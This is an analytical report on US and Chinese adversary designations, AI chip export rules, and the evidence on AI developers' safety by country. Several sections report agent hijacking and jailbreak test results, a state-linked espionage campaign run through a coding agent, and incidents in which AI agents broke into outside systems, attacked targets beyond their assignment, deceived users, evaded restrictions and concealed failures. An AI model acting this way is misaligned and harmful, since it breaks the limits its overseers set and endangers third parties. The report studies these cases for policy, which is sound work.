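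To be listed under the Justice Department's data rule, issued in January 2025, a country must meet nearly the same standard of hostile conduct as a foreign adversary and also pose a significant risk of exploiting sensitive data about Americans. The concern is that a hostile government could use AI to search millions of health or location records for people to blackmail, or use the records to train better systems. Congress defined "covered nation" by naming four countries, without giving similar reasoning, in a law that stops the Pentagon from buying certain magnets and metals from them. It used the same four in the 2024 law that forced a sale of TikTok. That law could also affect some AI apps if companies in those countries control them.

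### Where Venezuela now stands

Venezuela joined these lists at different times and for different reasons, and it is now leaving them unevenly. Every year from 2006 to at least 2025, the secretary of state found that the country was not cooperating fully with American efforts against terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That finding bars arms sales, which is the condition for D:5. In May 2019 BIS moved Venezuela into D:1 and added it to the nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile groups. The abstract of *Revisions to Country Group Designations for Venezuela* (2019) lists the arrival of foreign military personnel and equipment among the agency's concerns.

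In January 2026, American forces seized Maduro in a raid on Caracas. The United States recognised his former vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as head of state on 5 March. It lifted its sanctions on her less than three months after the raid, according to Reuters' *US lifts sanctions on Venezuela acting president, opening door for assets control*.

Each list has responded differently:

- The Treasury's October proposal leaves Venezuela out. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) explains that the COINS Act covered the country only under Maduro's regime, which the Treasury says no longer exists.
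- The foreign-adversary list still named Maduro on 7 August, seven months after his capture. It has never named Venezuela as a country.
- BIS's table still had Venezuela in all five D groups in late August.

Under these lists, an American could invest in an AI company in Caracas, but the company's purchases of advanced chips would face the same headquarters rule as a Chinese firm's. This difference is hard to explain as a judgment about AI, and it comes largely from how the restrictions were drafted. Congress tied the investment restriction to one leader's government, so it lapsed when that government ended. The chip rule relies on a listing that names the whole country, which lasts until an official removes it.

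The Venezuelan case also raises doubts about what the changes reward. Rodríguez was Maduro's ally, and Reuters notes that many senior officials from Maduro's government remained under sanctions. But the government has become friendlier to Washington, opening its oil and mining industries to foreign capital. Friendliness is a legitimate reason to remove a country from an adversary list, but it would not help an investor judge the quality of a hypothetical Venezuelan AI laboratory.

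### What the criteria leave out

Supporters can reasonably defend these lists as they stand by saying that they were never meant to grade AI developers. But in that case, the lists cannot be used as evidence that the countries on them are unsafe AI developers.

The criteria produce both false positives and false negatives when people use them to identify unsafe AI developers. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly and published the results would still face every restriction. A reckless developer in Canada would not put the country on any of these lists, even if its model helped someone make a biological weapon.

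The closest thing to an exception is the phrase "security and safety of United States persons" in the foreign-adversary test. A secretary of commerce might argue that a government had endangered Americans by allowing its laboratories to release dangerous models. The argument would be weak, because the test was written for hostile conduct and none of the documents the regulation names is an assessment of how developers test or secure their systems.

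### Listing a company instead

The Entity List lets BIS restrict a particular company, institution or person without making a finding about a country. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party some or all of the goods that American rules cover. Under BIS's regulations, a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is listed. It can add a party if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

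In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer of language models, to its Entity List, saying that the company's AI research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. The listing did not cover other Chinese laboratories, although the country-wide chip rules still applied to them.

Listing a company is more precise than restricting a whole country, and fairer to the other firms there. The government needs evidence about the company it restricts, and the company can ask BIS to remove it from the list. But smugglers can set up a new company faster than a committee can list it. Country controls and the headquarters rule are harder to evade this way, but they also restrict firms that have done nothing wrong.

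The two methods also work together, since a diversion claim can lead to either kind of listing. Under the November rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" risk a worse status in the export-control system, import restrictions or new chip licences, and the people and companies involved risk being put on the Entity List. According to The Vanguard USA, the US government has wanted to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Listing it would be an accusation against one firm, while the November designation applies to almost every buyer in the country.

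### China's and Europe's versions

China's Unreliable Entity List, which its commerce ministry created in September 2020, also names organisations and people rather than countries. The ministry can list a foreign party that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that breaks normal market principles by cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese business. The second ground obviously responds to American sanctions, since a foreign supplier that complies with them may be listed for cutting off a Chinese business. Listed parties can lose the right to trade with China or invest there.

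China put the first companies on the list in February 2023, naming Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon and citing their arms sales to Taiwan. In October 2025 the ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them and had found parts made by TSMC in Huawei's AI processors. Its research had produced evidence relevant to the American diversion claim, though the firm makes neither weapons nor AI models.

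China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, can apply to whole countries. It allows the government to assess the risk of export destinations, keep a control list of foreign buyers, and retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. In December 2024 the commerce ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, but it later suspended the ban during a trade truce. China's criteria, like those of the United States, concern how a foreign government treats the country making the list.

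In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a different test, in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate countries as posing cybersecurity concerns. It could then treat suppliers based in such a country, or controlled from it, as high-risk and exclude them from important parts of European networks. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove listed suppliers' key components from their networks. The proposal names no country, but the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE are the most likely targets. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

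The proposed European criteria include whether a country's laws make companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, whether independent courts can check such powers, and whether hackers based there have attacked others. China closely fits the first criterion, since it has required companies to report flaws in their products within 48 hours since 2021. These criteria come closer to judging the technology itself than any of the American lists do, because a government that learns of a flaw early could use it against everyone who runs the product. But they still test whether users can trust the supplier's government, so an AI model with no hidden flaws could pass and still give a stranger instructions for making a nerve agent.

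## What is known about the safety of AI developers, by country

The official lists are not based on evidence about safety, but they could happen to match it. If the countries that the US government treats as hostile also had the most careless AI developers, it would matter less in practice whether a country was listed as an adversary or as an unsafe developer.

Detailed evidence about safety exists only for the United States and China, which is on all seven American lists. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that American and Chinese developers make the vast majority of models that could power agents capable of cyber breaches on their own. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. Nobody seems to have published comparable tests of a model from Iran, North Korea or Cuba, so there is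 no basis for calling those countries' developers careless or careful.

### American government tests of Chinese models

The most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the US Commerce Department. The department also issues the chip controls. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published results comparing three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. American civilian agencies now exclude DeepSeek's technology from their systems.

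Two of the results bear directly on safety. The first was about agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The second was about jailbreaking, or wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

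These gaps are too large to be due to chance, and they are probably the best evidence for a safety claim against any Chinese developer, but they concern one company's models from 2025. The US government drew a broader conclusion than the tests supported. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. "Foreign AI" would include French and Canadian models, which CAISI had not tested.

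CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Its developer, Z.ai, was formerly called Zhipu and is on BIS's Entity List. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the model succeeded. Attacks that CAISI generated automatically needed more attempts to work than they did on other open-weight models, but fewer than on closed American ones.

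GLM-5.2's refusals were uneven. It refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it did not refuse any of the 10 tasks in which CAISI had it work step by step on exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. The biology test measured how willing a model was to answer and in how much detail, but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted the same as a useful one.

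The 2025 and 2026 tests differ too much to show how far Chinese safeguards have improved, but they do show that Chinese models no longer simply lack safeguards. CAISI's other reports contain less about safety than their reputation suggests, and two of the five main evaluations include no safeguard results.

| Chinese model | Report | Result on safeguards or security |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
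| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Resisted public hijacking attacks but never refused exploit work |
| Kimi K3 (joint test with the UK) | July 2026 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

CAISI measured capability and censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. That is a reason to distrust it on Chinese politics, but not evidence of whether it would help somebody attack a hospital. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost.

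### Capability and safeguards

The harm someone can do with a model depends on the model's capabilities and on how much of them its safeguards block. Only the safeguards are much evidence of how careful the developer was. A weak model with no safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model whose safeguards occasionally fail, even though the weak model's developer was more careless.

The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how easily people can confuse capability with safety. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, is mainly a study of capability. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to taking control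 of the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points means little. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control in any of the 41 cases, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. Real networks are harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm.

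American models scored highest, but these scores don't measure how dangerous the models are in public use. To measure the most the closed American models could do, the institutes switched off their system-level safeguards, which are filters that a company places around a model to block harmful requests. The public gets these models with the filters on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes this caveat and adds that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks is a real criticism of Moonshot, but the same test includes no equivalent result for an American company.

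CAISI handled this better in its report on GLM-5.2. It turned the American models' filters off for the capability tests and on for the safeguard tests, so the safeguard tests compare the models as people would use them.

Weak safeguards matter more as open-weight models improve. CAISI points out that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however well they performed in a test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report written with the House committee on China, says removing them costs a few thousand dollars of compute. The committees also report that in September 2026 an American developer judged Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Mythos Preview is an American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai and has an interest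 in alarming Congress, but the committees report that CAISI's parent institute also called the Z.ai model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

The committees also describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, a Chinese model has already contributed to serious crime. But the relevant fault is open release without lasting safeguards, and American companies also publish model weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A safety list that penalised this practice would have to include American firms too, unless it set a capability threshold that only the Chinese models crossed.

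### What developers and regulators publish

Chinese developers publish little about their safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and that only nine models had one by the day of launch.

The 3.6% figure depends partly on how SemiAnalysis counted models. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that released one model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of eight. SemiAnalysis also warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name versions and sizes differently. A missing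 result does not prove that a company ran no test. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but SemiAnalysis did not count general statements like this.

SemiAnalysis also found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, meaning a system escaping human direction. This finding does not depend on how one counts releases. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, so the leading American developers probably disclose more, but nobody has counted how many of the hundreds of smaller American releases come with a safety result.

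Chinese institutes test domestic models. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The newsletter ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT rated nine as medium risk and four as low or controllable. But CAICT has anonymised most of its results, so a foreign buyer, or a foreign government drawing up a list, cannot tell which companies did badly.

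Outside ratings of companies' safety practices don't divide neatly by country either. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. American companies scored higher on average, but xAI and Meta received grades in the D range, as did all three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

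Openness also raises a company's score on the index, because the experts can grade only what companies publish or tell them. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that voluntary disclosure is less customary among Chinese companies, which rely more on state regulation. This difference is a fair excuse for a low mark on disclosure, but not for a developer that has published nothing about whether its model could help make a pathogen.

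Chinese officials recognise much the same dangers as their Western counterparts. According to Arab 48, the version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework dated 14 September 2026 warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do. A national standards committee prepared the framework under the supervision of the internet regulator. However, SemiAnalysis says it creates no mandatory duties that increase with a model's capability. China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users.

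In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a more specific Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It proposes "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" as earlier warnings. It resembles the safety policies of the leading American companies and, like them, is voluntary.

The American federal government doesn't require much more. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The two countries differ more in what their leading companies choose to publish about dangerous capabilities than in what their national governments require.

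### Espionage with an American model

The conduct of a country's government and companies is also evidence, but it is easy to confuse evidence that a country is an adversary with evidence that its AI developers are unsafe. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used the company's coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at only a few points. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

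If Anthropic's attribution is right, the GTG-1002 campaign is good evidence for the adversary claim, because it shows people working for the Chinese state using AI against foreign companies and governments. But the group used an American model, Anthropic's, after misrepresenting the purpose of the work to it. The campaign is therefore not evidence of carelessness at any Chinese laboratory, and any weakness in safeguards it reveals would be Anthropic's. The model fabricated some of its results, so the operators had to check them by hand, which limited the damage.

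### Accusations of copying

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling competitors' models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a common and legitimate technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three firms, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against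 U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

That last phrase turns an accusation against companies into one against a country, and it is the weakest part of the case. Knowing about a practice is not the same as ordering it, and "likely" marks even the knowledge as a judgment. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have compressed a longer campaign into one sentence, but the mistake makes it harder to accept their other claims without checking them.

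Kimi K3 drew the most public argument. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers, a separate claim about diversion. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (ASCII.jp, 2026) mentions doubts that distillation on this scale was possible in the 15 days between Fable's public release and Kimi K3's. Those doubts are weaker if Moonshot had access in June, when Anthropic briefly offered its most advanced models.

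Some independent evidence supports the American side. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed Kimi K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A model might well do this if it was trained on Claude's answers, or if it was trained on a large sample of the internet, where people have posted a great many of those answers. The analysis alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

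The six companies have said little in public. AFP contacted all of them except StepFun, which it could not immediately reach, and Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as responding that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale.

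The ministry is right that American companies build on Chinese work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, the American developer of the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. But Moonshot publishes its models for others to use, while the American accusation is about false accounts and disguised access, a difference the ministry's reply does not address.

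The accusations of distillation, even if all true, are stronger evidence of dishonesty and breach of contract than of danger. Distillation would be evidence of danger if the copy acquired the original's abilities without its refusals. Testers can measure this directly, whatever the model's origin.

### Break-ins by American companies' own agents

The most serious accidents on record in 2026 involve American developers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. METR, an independent evaluation group, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models.

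Many news reports said the models at Hugging Face had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject this description because it shifts responsibility from the people who switched off safeguards and failed to contain the test. Their reading makes the episode more relevant to a claim that developers are unsafe, since that claim is about carelessness. If a Chinese company had done the same to an American one, American officials would surely have cited it as proof that Chinese developers were unsafe, and might have called it an attack.

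In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal belonging to Medicare, its public insurance scheme. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the public version may behave better. The attacks harmed nothing outside the simulation.

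No foreign government appears to have designated the United States an unsafe AI developer. Allies have a practical reason not to, because they depend on American models and chips. Woodward and Rogoyski worry mainly that Washington could cut off access, and they advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources and keep open-weight models in reserve. The leading open-weight models now come largely from China, so a country that followed this advice to protect itself from American decisions might end up relying on developers that the United States treats as hostile in its lists.

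China has had no public incident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but this is weak evidence that its developers are more careful. The Indian Express mentions a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests. The Hugging Face break-in became public because the victim and then OpenAI disclosed it. A list based on known accidents would penalise companies that disclose them, giving developers a good reason not to.

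### Who runs the tests

CAISI's choice of which models to assess limits what anyone can conclude about countries from its evaluations. It is instructed to assess Chinese and other "adversary" systems, so it selects foreign models for safety testing by whether their country is considered hostile. A careless developer in a friendly country could escape notice because CAISI has no instruction to look there.

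The results seem more reliable than the selection. CAISI described its methods, reported findings that favoured GLM-5.2, and checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's own scores. It also chose its overall set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. This was useful because the choice of benchmarks can change the conclusion. DeepSeek's benchmarks put the model level with American ones about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one from eight months earlier. American companies also choose the tests for their own safety reports, so those reports warrant the same caution.

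The independence of the American tests is now less certain. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI, whose new name includes "super intelligence", had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some hope the White House connection will bring it more money and influence. Critics fear the government will alter or tone down its findings to suit the American industry. If that happened, foreign governments would have little reason to accept its assessment of a Chinese model.

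The difference between open and closed models complicates comparisons of Chinese and American AI. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without the extra filters that Z.ai may apply to its online service. It tested the American models through the companies' services, with their filters on. This is a fair test for a business that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but it may understate the protection in Z.ai's service. Testing gpt-oss, an open American model, in the same way as GLM-5.2 would help separate the effect of open release from that of Chinese development.

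A list based on all this evidence would only partly match the official ones. China would be a strong candidate because of its weak safeguards and poor disclosure, although Z.ai's results show that Chinese developers differ. The United States would also be a strong candidate, because its companies make the most capable models and have admitted to the worst accidents. Most of the other countries on the official lists would be left off because there is no evidence about them.

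The American government has acted on the danger of particular American models at least once. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, ostensibly because of the cyber risk. Users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else.

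## How a designation becomes a limit on AI chips

The licence requirement for Anthropic's models applied to every foreigner. American chip controls are more selective. A designation such as Country Group D:5 affects a sale only in combination with the details of the shipment and the review policy at the time.

Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, orders 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in 125 servers, from a supplier in Taiwan, and plans to rent them to a company whose parent is in Shanghai. Before the autumn of 2022, the supplier would not normally have needed an American licence. Now it needs one because the servers are going to Malaysia, which the US government treats as a diversion risk. It also needs one because the company renting the chips has a Chinese parent, a requirement based on the claim that China is an adversary.

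### Classifying the chip

The supplier first looks up the goods on the Commerce Control List, where each controlled product has a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them have the code 4A090. BIS created both codes in October 2022.

At first, a chip needed a licence only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-rate threshold made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass data to one another. But Nvidia could easily get under it by slowing the connection, and within weeks it was offering China the A800, which had the same computing power as the restricted A100.

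BIS closed this gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the agency replaced connection speed with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

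Under the main test since 2023, a chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density threshold stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones that customers then wire together. A lower band covers weaker data-centre chips, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

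The figures below follow from Nvidia's published speeds and chip sizes.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence since 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence required, with easier review since January 2026 |

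Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change, and the chip falls just below both limits in the lower band. BIS had expected chips like this. Mondaq describes a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the thresholds but defeat the purpose of the rule. Sellers may have to notify BIS before exporting them, and BIS may restrict them later.

The security case for the 2023 revision is that if China's military should not have the A100, it should not have a chip that does the same calculations with slower links. The commercial objection is that companies spend years designing products to meet a published limit and then lose the market when the limit changes.

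The industry had already objected more broadly to the 2022 rule. SIA (2024), the trade association of American chipmakers, told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80% of American semiconductor sales. Chipmakers also spend a larger share of their sales on research than any other American industry except pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, so lost exports could eventually lead to weaker American chips. That is a serious argument, but the 80% figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it is weak evidence of how much chipmakers would lose if one class of processor were kept out of China. Congress has also supported the industry, appropriating more than $50 billion for domestic chip research and manufacturing since 2022, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

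### Chips made outside the United States

The H100s in the Johor order may never pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and another company puts them into servers, so it isn't obvious why an American licence should matter.

Under the foreign direct product rule, American law treats a chip made abroad much as if it had been exported from the United States, provided it meets two conditions. The first concerns how the chip was made. TSMC uses American software and equipment to design, print and test chips, which is enough for a chip of the controlled type to meet this condition. The second concerns where the chip is going and who is involved.

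In October 2022 BIS wrote a version of this rule for advanced computing chips going to China. The 2023 revision extended it to the new destinations and to companies headquartered in China but located elsewhere. The headquarters test can apply very widely. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, since repealed, it covered a company headquartered in a D:5 country even if the company was only the purchaser or an intermediate recipient, not the final user. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added more such rules and also covered chipmaking equipment.

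American export law usually does not apply to foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The November 2026 rule on data centres has no such exception, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so sellers are still subject to it when most of a server comes from outside the United States.

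The same logic applies to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), BIS considers advanced chips designed by Chinese companies probably subject to American rules wherever they are made, because the factory probably used American technology. BIS also thinks their makers may have broken those rules. Dealing in goods while knowing of such a violation is an offence, so a Malaysian company that installs Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's could be at risk too.

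The security argument is that nobody should profit from an illegally made chip. But the guidance also benefits Nvidia by discouraging foreign customers from buying from its main Chinese rival. BIS bases the warning on what is "likely" rather than on findings about each shipment, so foreign buyers have to decide how much legal risk to accept with fairly little information.

### The destination and the owner

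After classifying the servers, the supplier checks where they are going. The 2022 controls on these chips were aimed at China. In 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, because Chinese buyers were using companies elsewhere to get round the controls.

Exporters should check BIS's own table, because advice can quickly go out of date. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm Katten published on 24 November, still includes Cambodia in Country Group D:5, although BIS had already removed it.

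The supplier then has to find out who owns the buyer. If the Shanghai group owned the Johor operator, the October 2023 headquarters rule (partly in section 744.23 of the export regulations) would require a licence even for servers going to Norway.

Without such a rule, a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Oslo and place its orders from there. But headquarters are only a rough guide to who controls the chips. A company that moves its headquarters and its parent out of China may no longer be covered, even if the same people run it, while a subsidiary that deals only with Norwegian hospitals remains covered because of its parent. BIS's diligence rules now also require suppliers and data centres to check for Chinese ownership and control, and these checks may reveal some relocated companies.

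The headquarters rule is the purest application of the adversary claim, because BIS does not have to show that the subsidiary has smuggled anything or built a dangerous model, or even that it has any connection with the army.

### Renting instead of buying

The Johor operator in the example is not Chinese, so the headquarters rule does not obviously apply to it. Until recently, many Chinese companies lawfully used American chips by renting time on them from operators like this one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s. Some of those chips were probably smuggled onward, but the article points out that there was little need to smuggle chips that Chinese companies could apparently rent legally.

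Officials already had some power over what buyers did with chips. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by their speed and the space they occupy. In May 2025 it warned suppliers about rented data centres. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS said that training a model for a company from a D:5 country was a warning sign, or "red flag", of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that trained such a model could be put on the Entity List. But none of this stopped a Malaysian data centre from renting chips to a Chinese retailer.

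The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24, which requires a licence for chips going to data centres that rent more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. An interim final rule applies immediately, while the agency is still collecting comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues on security grounds that a model trained on rented chips can help design weapons or run a cyberattack just as well as one trained on chips the developer owns. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) observes that BIS now treats remote access as diversion, even though the hardware never moves. Here too the diversion claim depends on the adversary claim, because the Malaysian operator is otherwise only renting its own property to a paying customer.

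Politics influenced the timing of the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the Commerce Department's rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

BIS also claims that some renting was already illegal. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says that this included compute as well as hardware. National Law Review mocks the agency for discovering a prohibition three years after writing it. WilmerHale reads the claim more narrowly, as applying the older rule where a Chinese company buys the chips or is the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total compute. BIS wants companies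 that broke this rule to report themselves. Even on the narrower reading, an operator that relied on the agency's earlier advice about cloud services has reason to feel unfairly treated.

### The Malaysian data centre

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 of them to reach the threshold of 12 million. TechCrunch rounds this to 750. With 1,000 H100s, the Johor data centre would give its tenant 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier would need a licence. With 700, the total would be 11.1 million, and section 744.24 would not apply.

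But the smaller arrangement may still need a licence for other reasons. New H100s going to Malaysia generally need one whoever the tenant is. If the data centre had only 1,000 chips, a tenant using 700 of them would have 70% of the centre's compute, so the older section 744.23 would apply. The table covers several versions of the deal, all with a tenant whose parent company is in Shanghai, and leaves aside the separate requirement for Malaysia.

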